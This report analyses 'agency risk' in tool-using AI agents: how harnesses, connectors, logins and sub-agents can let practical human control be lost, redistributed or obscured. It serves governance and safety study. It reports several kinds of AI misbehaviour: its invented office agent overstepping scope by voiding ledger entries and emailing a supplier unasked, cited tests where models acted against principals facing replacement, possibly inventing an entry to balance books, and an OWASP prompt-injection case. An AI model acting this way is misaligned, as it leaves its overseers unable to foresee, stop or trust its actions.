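# Agency risk in tool-using AI agents: how practical control is lost, redistributed or made opaque

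## How a tool-using agent turns a request into actions

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, letting it choose and use tools until a task ends. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send the email, edit the file or change the database record itself. Microsoft (2026) says its Copilot assistant can send mail, create documents and update calendar entries. The company also lets organisations build their own agents and connect them to business systems.

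People who give an agent this kind of access usually expect to stay in control of it. Agency risk is the risk that practical control over the agent's actions is lost, passes to someone else or becomes opaque, even when the formal permissions and instructions are in place. How that can happen depends on the steps between a request and an action, most of which the user never sees.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. The model only produces text. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and applies permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for a harness: it must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools to observe and change something outside the model; manage what enters and leaves the model's input; and have at least one control that does not depend on the model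 following instructions.

The running example is invented but ordinary. A small company has an office agent with access to its mail, shared files, accounting system and calendar. The finance manager types "clear up the duplicate supplier invoices" and adds that the agent must not pay anything without asking her. That condition is a standing instruction, a rule she gives once and intends to apply to the whole task.

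### Once round the loop

The harness gathers everything the model will read, called the assembled context, and sends it to the model. The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to run it with. For example, a tool call might request a search of the ledger for entries with the same supplier and amount. Generating the call changes nothing outside the model. The harness then checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model for the next step.

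In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*, gives a shorter example in which an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. This takes four rounds, but the number of rounds is unlimited unless the developer sets a cap.

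In both products, the loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, so the stopping signal is the model's own output. A developer may add a separate verifier that compares the finished work with the request, and de Macedo lists this among the parts that not every harness has.

In Anthropic's kit, the permission check lets a developer approve some tools in advance, block others regardless of any other setting, and leave the rest to an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse each proposed action. After a refusal, the model receives the rejection as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

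The finance manager's rule about payments could therefore be either a sentence in the model's context or a block on the payment tool. The sentence works only while it remains in the context and the model follows it, whereas the block works whatever the model generates, at least for that tool. Only the block would satisfy de Macedo's fourth condition. A manager who types her rule into a chat box cannot easily tell which of the two she has.

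### What the model reads, and who wrote it

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains that a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the context has to contain enough of the task's history for the next choice to make sense. At the thirtieth step, the model receives the manager's request only if the harness has included it in that step's context, along with a good deal of other text by several authors.

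| Item in the context | Who writes it | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor, often with additions by the deployer | General rules of conduct, house rules |
| Tool descriptions | The vendor, or the author of a connector | What the ledger search does and which values it needs |
| User messages | The user | "Clear up the duplicate supplier invoices" |
| Standing instructions | The user or the deployer, in the chat or in a stored file | Pay nothing without asking |
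| Tool results | Whoever produced the data, outsiders included | Ledger rows, scanned invoices, a supplier's email |
| Earlier model output | The model | Its plan and its previous tool calls |
| Memory | Often the model, in notes that the harness stored earlier | Which suppliers bill the same sum every month |
| Summaries | The model or a vendor's service | A digest of the first forty steps |

The vendor here is the company that supplies the model, the harness or both, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. Before adding the user's request, Codex, for example, inserts a description of the permissions in force, any instructions from a configuration file, further instructions collected from several sources, and a note on the current folder. Each message has a role label that determines its priority. From highest priority to lowest, the labels are system, developer,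 user and assistant. In Bolin's account, the collected instructions and the note on the folder have the same "user" label as the request that the person typed.

The assembly also affects how well the agent works. Peleg Pelc and colleagues report that a change as small as removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history measurably affects performance.

Every model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call. When a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces earlier parts of the context with something shorter, which is called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user had to start compaction with a command, and the model then wrote a summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the session passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. The model can no longer use anything the replacement leaves out, which can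 include a standing instruction.

### Connectors, credentials and sub-agents

The office agent reaches the accounting system through a connector. The dominant open standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* likens to a universal plug. An MCP server is a small program that wraps a service, such as a calendar or a web browser, and offers its functions as tools to any compatible agent. The server's developer writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the server can change its list of tools during a session.

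The harness's protections do not always extend to these tools. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can access. Tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own guardrails. If the office agent ran on such a harness, only the accounting connector and the accounting login would limit what it could do to the ledger.

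Much of what an agent can do also depends on its credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens it uses. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the research paper behind the institute's summary, gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with a login, or a tool for running code with an access token. If the user withholds one of these, the other two still work. A login also tends to give the agent the rights of the account, which are wider than the task requires. An agent that logs in to find duplicate invoices may also be able to delete or pay them.

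Some harnesses include a tool that starts another agent. This sub-agent runs within the same session and, in Anthropic's definition, reports only to its parent. If asked to read the suppliers' emails, a sub-agent would report back to the office agent, which would continue from that report.

### The first five steps of the invoice task

Suppose the deployer connected the agent to the accounting system with the finance manager's own login, which can view, edit and void entries and schedule payments. The agent can run searches, edit the ledger and send emails without an approval prompt. Nobody has blocked the payment tool, so the rule about payments exists only as a sentence in the agent's context.

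1. The model requests a ledger search for entries with the same supplier and amount. The harness runs it, and the result lists six pairs.
2. The model requests the scanned invoices from the shared files. Four of the pairs turn out to be one document that somebody entered twice. In the other two pairs the invoice numbers differ.
3. The model requests a mail search for the two suppliers concerned. One of them wrote in March that its second invoice replaces the first. No email explains the other pair. The supplier's sentence is now in the context alongside the manager's.
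4. The model requests that the accounting system void one entry in each of the four plain duplicates. The permission rules allow ledger edits, and the connector returns four confirmations.
5. The model requests an email to the supplier whose two invoices remain unexplained, asking which one is valid. The harness sends it from the manager's account.

The agent has moved no money, so it has kept to the standing instruction. But it has changed the ledger and sent a message in the manager's name to someone outside the company, and her request mentioned neither. "Clear up" could have meant listing the suspect entries for her to review, marking each one, or doing what the agent did. The loop ran the same way in all five steps, and nothing in it marked the point where the agent went from reading the books to changing them.

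### Why a result belongs to the whole configuration

With a read-only accounting login, the same model and the same request could have produced no more than a list of suspect entries and perhaps an email. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, build this observation into their unit of analysis, a configured system

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness term covers a lot, from memory and tool definitions to retries and the handling of credentials. The supplier who received the email is in none of the four terms as a delegator or an operator. Zhu and Cai keep affected people separate on purpose, since they can bear the consequences of an action without having authorised anything.

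Their main evidence is SWE-agent, a system that gave a language model purpose-built commands for finding, editing and testing code. It solved 12.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software repair jobs, on the first attempt. That score is long out of date, but the comparison behind it is still useful because it showed that redesigning the interface substantially improved the results with the same underlying model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also cites this comparison. The evidence comes from coding, where tests can check the outcome, and it doesn't provide an estimate of how much the harness matters in other work, such as accounting. It does show that a success or failure can't be attributed to the model alone without further tests. If an agent deletes the wrong files in an experiment, the finding is about that model in that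 harness, with those particular tools and permissions.

The same reasoning applies to claims that agents are getting better. Zhu and Cai distinguish three kinds of improvement: a model that chooses its actions better, a harness that exposes more tools, and a system with more reliable authorisation, checking and recovery. In the work they reviewed, the evidence for the first two was often more direct than for the third. This comparison is an informed judgement from a critical review of selected literature, not a measurement of the field.

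### What 177,000 tools show

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted the tools offered by public MCP servers, using servers collected from GitHub and a registry called Smithery and covering November 2024 to February 2026. The search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and entries without any user endorsement, and used a language model to filter out pages that were not working servers with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, up from about 4,900 public tools a year earlier.

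The language model then sorted the tools by what they do, using categories from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. In the invoice task, the first three steps use perception tools and the last two use action tools. Of all the published tools, 50.6% were perception tools, 36.0% were action tools and 13.4% were reasoning tools. But action tools accounted for 64.8% of downloads over the whole period, and perception tools for 31.7%.

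The share of action tools in downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. (A chart caption in the institute's summary gives the starting figure as 24%.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These are also the hardest to govern by permitting or blocking a named tool, because the same browser tool can open a harmless page or submit a payment form. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Business and finance tools still made up only about 5% of server downloads, compared with 90% for software and IT.

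These figures are based on downloads, so they measure what developers install. They are weak evidence of what agents then do, because an installed tool may never run. Only 3,854 of the servers have download data, and Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with one reading tool and nine acting tools therefore adds nine uses to the action side for each installation, even if its owner only ever reads. The sorting is also imperfect, as human validators agreed with the language model on 81% of the labels. The rise from 27% to 65% is probably too large to be explained away by errors of this size, but its direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

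The count also does not show which login a tool used, whether a person had to approve its calls, or what request it was serving. The data leave out tools that companies build for themselves. If the office agent's accounting connector were built in-house, the data would include neither its voided entries nor its power to schedule payments.

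## What practical control over an agent requires

Practical control over an agent is the ability to do what one's formal rights over it permit. The finance manager had formal control over everything the office agent did with the invoices. She made the request, the login was hers, and she was entitled to read the log, end the session or withdraw the agent's access at any time. The agent still voided four ledger entries that she may only have wanted listed. Practical control consists of six abilities: to set the scope of the task, foresee the agent's likely actions, notice what is happening, stop it in time, undo it, and trace it to a cause and a person.

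### Six abilities, and how each can be missing

Two of these matter before the agent starts. Setting the scope means deciding which actions the request authorises, in a form that limits the agent. Suppose the accounting connector can only be switched on or off. The manager is entitled to let the agent search the ledger while forbidding it to void entries, but she has no way to do so.

To foresee what an agent will do, a user needs to know what kinds of action are likely, but not every step. If the agent shows her a plan that reads "review duplicates, tidy the ledger" and she approves it, she has used her right to review the plan but still doesn't know that tidying includes voiding entries. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) contrasts agents with older automation such as trading bots, for which an observer could mostly list, at design time, the permitted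 actions and the ways of failing. Nobody can draw up a complete list of these for an agent.

While the task runs, the manager needs to notice the agent's actions and understand them well enough to judge them. She can open the log at any time, but if it has 400 lines for one morning and the line that matters reads "record updated", she will probably miss it. In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. They also warned that the model's written reasoning could grow too long for a user to follow.

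To control an agent, a user must be able to stop it before it causes harm. If the office agent has handed the mail search to a sub-agent, a stop button that ends only the parent leaves the sub-agent running. Shavit and colleagues argue that the user should be able to end both. They also describe an agent that is stopped while arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen.

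To undo an agent's action, a user often has to notice it in time. A right to cancel a purchase doesn't help if it expires before the user learns of the purchase. In another invented case from the white paper, a user asks an agent for help buying the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user finds out too late to get a refund.

Tracing means connecting an action to what led to it and to the person whose authority the agent was using. The company may audit its own ledger, but the agent worked through the manager's login, so the audit trail lists the four voided entries under her name, as if she had voided them herself. Shavit and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, and Tang and Saadé would also record the scope of its authorisation and the circumstances in which it acted. A good record can inform the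 decision about who should answer for an action, but cannot settle it.

### When a stop comes in time

It is possible to state exactly when a stop is early enough. Start the clock when the agent begins the unwanted action. The stop is in time only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_halt < t_irreversible,

where the terms on the left are the time a person takes to notice the action, the time to decide on a halt, and the time for the halt to take effect. The term on the right is the time until the first effect that nobody can reverse. The halt has taken effect only when everything acting for the agent has stopped, including sub-agents and queued jobs.

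The numbers in these two examples are invented. In the slow task, an agent with permission to prepare payments adds a wrong payment to a batch. The bank collects the batch four hours later, and the manager reads a digest every hour. In the fast task, an agent sends faulty account statements to 300 suppliers, one every two seconds, while the manager watches the screen.

| | Payment batch | Supplier emails | Supplier emails, held for one minute |
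|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 60 min | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time to decide | 20 min | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time for the halt to take effect | 5 min | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 85 min | 45 s | 45 s |
| First irreversible effect | 240 min | 2 s | 62 s |
| In time? | Yes, with 155 min to spare | No, 22 emails have gone | Yes, with 17 s to spare |

A manager who checks once an hour has control over the payment, but even constant watching gives her none over the first email. If she noticed twice as fast, she would still be 28 seconds too late. Delaying the irreversible effect helps, for example by holding each message in an outbox for a minute, provided that halting the agent also deletes the messages waiting there. An approval prompt also delays the effect, since the action waits for an answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is carefully considered.

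She still has some control after missing the deadline. Her stop spares 278 suppliers, so she controls how far the error spreads even though she couldn't prevent it. Conversely, people may be able to halt an agent in time but not want to. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that ending an agent's work can cause large losses where a business depends on that work.

### A stop button without a view, and a view without a stop button

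A user might have a button that instantly halts an agent and all its sub-agents, but no log, no messages and no sight of the results until somebody complains. She could take any length of time to notice a problem, so she can't count on stopping the agent before it does something irreversible. She could press the button every ten minutes as a precaution. Shavit and colleagues describe a similar safeguard, in which an agent times out until a person has reviewed its work and reauthorised it. But this user has nothing to review, so her button only lets her choose whether to use the agent at all.

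A user may have a full and clear view of every action but be unable to intervene until the task is over. If the agent only edits documents and the system keeps every earlier version, she can undo any changes afterwards, so she is not much worse off than someone with a stop button. If the agent sends emails or moves money, she can only watch. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The user can also give the agent a narrower scope next time, which gives her some control over a series of tasks even if she had none over the current one.

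The six abilities are therefore not interchangeable. A person has to notice an unwanted action before she can deliberately stop or undo it. Stopping and undoing can substitute for each other, but only when the effects are reversible. So a person can control some of an agent's effects and not others. The finance manager, for example, may control what happens to the ledger but not what the agent sends from her outbox.

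### Meaningful human control

Arguably, if the agent reliably does what the user with the blind stop button has reason to want, she does not need to see what it is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make this idea precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, an influential philosophical paper. They wrote mainly about weapons, where diplomats and campaigners were demanding "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They began with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

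The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Respond" here means that the behaviour would have been different if the reasons or the facts had been different, a sense taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Good results alone do not establish this. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

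The office agent made no payment, but it may have met nothing that called for one, so this does not show that it tracks the manager's rule. A test would have to consider what the agent would have done if a supplier's email had demanded immediate settlement. It would also have to vary the manager's reasons, for example by considering whether the agent would still have sent its question if the company were in a legal dispute with the supplier and she wanted no contact.

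The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could happen in an office if the vendor's engineers know how often the model misreads vague requests, but the manager who will have to answer to the suppliers thinks "clear up" will get her a list.

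On this account, a person's presence at each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. A user who can stop an agent but can't see what it is doing doesn't fully meet the standard either, because the system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", which means somebody must be able to check that it does.

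Several objections concern whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they differ over which reasons are relevant. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a later restatement, also denies that tracking is value neutral. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, examines an ambiguity in the account and raises a further worry. If the reasons worth tracking apply to everyone, as a reason to avoid needless harm does, then tracking them cannot identify anyone in particular as the system's controller. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that reasons attach to people through their roles. The finance manager has a duty of accuracy towards suppliers because of her post. This reply works where there is an identifiable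 role-holder, and they accept that it limits the account to such cases.

A system can also track the wrong level of reason. Baum and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields perfectly but fails to serve the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An agent can similarly handle each step sensibly but miss the purpose of the task.

Decisions made before deployment may not count as control at all. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when language-model agents combine intelligence data for military use, their actions are too far removed from the human judgement exercised in development and testing. It also argues that people could oversee these agents only through other AI tools, which would have to interpret the data too. The argument is strongest where the first irreversible effect may be a death. Distance between judgement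 and outcome is easier to accept in an accounts department whose ledger can be restored.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately allow a system to count as under meaningful human control without always tracking its user's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of somebody else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. That makes sense if the aim is to ensure that some human remains responsible, but it is the main difficulty for agency risk. An office agent that put the vendor's preferences ahead of the manager's could qualify, even though the manager had lost control of it. Practical control also needs a named holder and a time limit for stopping the agent, and the philosophical account specifies neither. The account does suggest that checking whether the agent would have acted differently under a different instruction is a better test of scope than a clean record.

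### The comparison with employees and contractors

Economists describe delegation as a principal handing a task to an agent, who usually has interests of their own. The principal may not know what the agent is like before hiring them (adverse selection) or what the agent does afterwards (moral hazard). Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one the agent delivered.

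*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a worker digs. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500. The probability of the larger find is 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he slacks. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working hard, so he slacks. The owner pays him the minimum of zero, since he has no other job to go to, and her expected profit is $1,000. In this example, a $100 bonus for the larger find aligns his interests with hers by making hard work worthwhile, even though she still cannot see him dig. Her expected profit rises to 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433.

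The principal-agent model assumes that an agent has information its principal lacks, which fits AI agents well. Rauba and colleagues note that a sub-agent works from a context its supervisor does not see, and that nobody can easily infer an AI model's behaviour from its parameters. They argue that the assumption of differing interests fits too, and cite simulated tests in which AI models acted against their principals' wishes in scenarios where they faced replacement.

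Kolt is more doubtful about the remedies. A bonus works on someone who wants money, which an AI agent doesn't by default. Making it want money would create the conflict of interest that the contract was supposed to resolve. Fines and damage to reputation have the same weakness. Many AI agent failures also come from a lack of competence rather than from motivation. The office agent gained nothing by voiding the entries, so there was no temptation for an incentive to offset. Kolt acknowledges limited but growing evidence of self-interested behaviour, and the tests that Rauba and colleagues cite add to it. These tests make the economic model more useful for studying deliberate deception, but it still doesn't describe a misread request well.

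*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard remedies, such as screening an agent before hiring, monitoring its work and bonding it with incentives. Screening and monitoring carry over to AI agents, though Kolt warns that speed and scale make monitoring expensive. Bonding mostly does not carry over, at least for the user. Rauba and colleagues divide a designed set of rules into a decision rule, which limits the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which attaches rewards and penalties to them. A block on the payment tool is a decision rule. The closest thing to a transfer rule is the reward used in training, which the finance manager has no say in. She could rely partly on pay and reputation to control an employee, but with the office agent she has to rely more on setting limits, stopping it and undoing its actions.

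### Does delegation always give up control?

A manager who must foresee and watch every step an agent takes to clear invoices might as well clear them herself. Delegating a task means giving up control over how someone else does it, so if every instance of this counted as a loss of control, all delegation would too.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and occasionally checking the totals would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. They propose that she exercise control before and after the work. Beforehand, she writes down the task's purposes and limits, the considerations that matter, and when the agent should hand a decision back to her. Afterward, she reads through what the agent did and revises the document.

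Human managers have long worked in roughly this way, setting goals beforehand and assessing results afterwards. But they can also ask an employee whether she understands why something matters, and rely on training and shared habits for much that nobody writes down. Such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its later behaviour, so more has to be explicit. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the routine takes a lot of time and that its documents could become a formality that only looks like control. They leave open whether current systems can support the routine, and argue that a high-risk system should not be deployed until it can.

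The objection is right about individual steps. Giving up control over them is harmless if the person delegating would accept any of the choices left open, or if she will notice a bad choice and can reverse it before anyone relies on it, without more effort or loss than she is willing to accept. She must also be able to take the authority back, which is why Tang and Saadé recommend treating authorisation as revocable. These conditions must hold for the choices taken together as well as for each one. The research-group leader's agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting and still, over a week, turn away mostly students who need supervision.

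In the invoice task, letting the agent decide which supplier to search for first did the manager no harm. Letting it void four entries was also harmless if the ledger keeps voided entries and she finds out before the accounts close. However, once the supplier has read the email, the manager can apologise or explain but can't take it back.

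## What counts as agency risk

Agency risk is the risk that practical control over an agent's actions is lost, redistributed or made opaque. An agent can pose this risk even if all its actions so far have turned out well, because the risk also concerns what people could have done about them. Judging whether an agent poses this risk requires identifying who was meant to control which actions.

Control is lost when nobody can steer or stop the agent in time. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this can happen when agents act faster than their nominal overseers can follow.

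Control is redistributed when someone other than the intended person steers the agent. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platform providers and advertisers whose objectives an agent may serve alongside its user's. If the office agent favoured suppliers that advertise with its vendor, the vendor would have some of the control that the finance manager believes she has.

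Control is opaque when nobody can tell who or what steered the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when several agents share a task, there may be no single record of all their work. The manager's instructions may have governed every step, but if she can't establish that, she can't rule out that a supplier's email influenced the agent, and she doesn't know what to correct next time. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) ranks opacity among the main ways agentic systems fail.

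### A term without a settled definition

"Agency risk" has no settled definition, partly because "agency" can mean an AI system's capacity to act, people's capacity to choose and act for themselves, or the legal and economic relationship in which one party acts for another.

Lists of AI risks often use "agency" to mean people's capacity to act for themselves. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, put overreliance, automation bias and the loss of meaningful human control under "Autonomy and Agency", and keep "Agentic AI" as a separate category. IBM's *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* describes the worry that agents could weaken people's ability to think critically and act independently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses an even wider category that includes people losing the ability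 to shape a fulfilling life. Someone could suffer any of these losses while keeping full control over a particular agent.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) comes closest to the definition used here. It defines "agency loss" as a failure in which an agent acting for someone departs from what it was authorised or expected to do, and the conditions of delegation contribute to the failure. In this report, agency risk also covers an agent that does what it was authorised and expected to do, if nobody could have stopped it or traced what it did.

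### OWASP's excessive agency

The best-known related idea is excessive agency, a term from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP identifies three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent's tools include functions the task doesn't need. Excessive permissions means the agent's login gives it more rights in another system than the task needs. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take high-impact actions without independent approval.

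OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail, using a tool that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft.

The office agent had all three problems. Its connector could schedule payments, the manager's login could edit the whole ledger, and the agent sent emails without approval. But removing unnecessary rights doesn't reduce the risk from rights the task needs. An agent that has to void duplicate invoices must be able to void invoices, so it could void the wrong ones.

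Agency risk also differs from excessive agency in the role of records. OWASP lists logging as a measure that can limit the damage from excessive agency but does not prevent it. A usable record is part of practical control, because without one nobody can reliably notice or trace an action. An agent with the minimum rights, approval for every high-impact action and no log would avoid excessive agency but still pose agency risk.

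Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list (OWASP, 2026), and attributes the rise to practitioners' view of the threat. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces as a new chapter after the project's earlier work on excessive agency.

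### Agency as a measurable property

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats agency as a property of the AI system that regulators could measure separately from its intelligence, and proposes three dimensions of it. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks, such as always voiding a suspect entry even when it could flag the entry instead. Independent operation is how far the system proceeds on its own assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing strategy when it meets obstacles.

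They propose an "agency slider" for each dimension. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, would read the dimension from the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1, and the system would shift the activations at selected layers:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α_d v_{d,ℓ}

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, v_{d,ℓ} is the direction training has linked to dimension d, and α_d is the strength of the push. A controller would adjust α_d until the probe's reading matched the target. With α_d at 1 or −1, the reading would move by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could use such measurements to set limits for particular industries and a ceiling for all agents, and that insurers could use them to price risk. Their paper reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that the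 proposal needs empirical validation.

Even a working slider would adjust only the model, and an agent's independence also depends on its harness. A model inclined to press ahead still has to wait if every tool call needs approval. The measurement also doesn't establish who controls the slider, and if only the vendor can move it, the finance manager gains no practical control.

### Loss of control

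The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely and severe these scenarios are. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The office agent is far from meeting the definition as long as the company can cancel its login. An agent that the vendor secretly steers doesn't meet it either, since somebody controls it.

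Other definitions set a lower bar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that diverge so far from authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so that even a chatbot getting round a guardrail technically counts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divides the range into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

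Agency risk overlaps with the lower end of this range, but the people who lose control may be different. A vendor's engineers may be able to predict and steer the office agent when the finance manager cannot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that works on the subject often leave "control" undefined, and argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. For example, if an agent floods suppliers with faulty statements, the manager loses control over her correspondence and nobody else gains it.

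### Misalignment, misuse and plain error

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework for agents, distinguishes misalignment from weak capability. A model is misaligned if its learned objectives do not reliably match what users and organisations intend. Weak capability is one source of error, since a weak model may misinterpret an instruction or fail to detect an unsafe situation. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. The hypothetical cases below show how each of these can differ from a failure of practical control.

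| Notion | Present while practical control holds | Absent while practical control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | The agent can delete entries without needing to, but each deletion waits a day for the manager's review | The agent has only the rights it needs, but the log doesn't separate its actions from hers |
| High measured agency | A persistent, independent agent works on a copy of the ledger, and the manager decides what to carry over | An agent that gives up easily still sends 300 faulty statements before anyone can stop it |
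| Loss of control, as in the Safety Report | Not possible, since nobody controls the system | The vendor steers the agent without the manager's knowledge |
| Misalignment | The agent favours one supplier, but it can only make proposals, and the manager sees the alternatives | The agent does what the manager wants, but she could not have stopped it if it hadn't |
| Misuse | The manager tells the agent to forge an invoice, and it does | Nobody means any harm, but the vendor's default settings decide which supplier gets paid first |
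| Plain error | The agent misreads an amount, and the manager corrects the draft | The agent reads every amount correctly but pays from an account she didn't know it could use |

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that far more capable systems could do what people intend and still erode human agency. It considers the objection that people have always traded some freedom for a safer life, and responds that someone would have to decide whether such a trade was acceptable, which is a political decision.

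### Five hard cases

If a chatbot gives the finance manager a false tax deadline and she acts on it, the error is harmful but isn't agency risk, because the chatbot only returned text and she decided what to do with it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how tools turn a model's mistakes into changes in the outside world. It also describes "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is warranted. Such debt could make this case look like agency risk, because a manager who files whatever the chatbot tells her isn't really making the decision. But she can take the decision back by checking the answer, without having to steer or stop anything. If an agent read the same false deadline and filed the tax return itself, practical control would be at issue.

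In another case, an agent deletes a folder of old contracts, and a fixed script would have deleted exactly the same files. Only the agent can pose agency risk, because an administrator can read the script beforehand and work out which files its rule will match, but she can't do that for the agent's choice. Even so, the agent's deletion isn't a case of agency risk if she checked the list of files before approving it and kept a backup, because she then had practical control. Someone who runs a script without reading it may foresee no more than an agent's user does, but ordinary code review already deals with that problem.

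When an agent obeys a malicious user, whether the case counts as agency risk depends on who was meant to control the agent. If a finance manager has full authority over an office agent and uses it to forge invoices, her control is intact and the case is misuse, not agency risk. If her employer meant to prevent this and couldn't, the employer has lost control. If a customer persuades a shop's service agent to give a refund that the shop never offers, the customer has taken control that belonged to the shop, so the case is both misuse and agency risk. Prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, also redistributes control.

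An agent's correct result still carries agency risk if no record links it to the request, the data, the tool calls and the login. Suppose an agent reconciles a year of accounts and the totals are right. Without such a record, the manager can't tell whether the agent found the missing payments or invented an entry to make the books balance. A record would let her check the work even if the model's inner workings remained obscure. That obscurity alone doesn't count as opaque control, because nobody can fully explain how any large language model produces its output.

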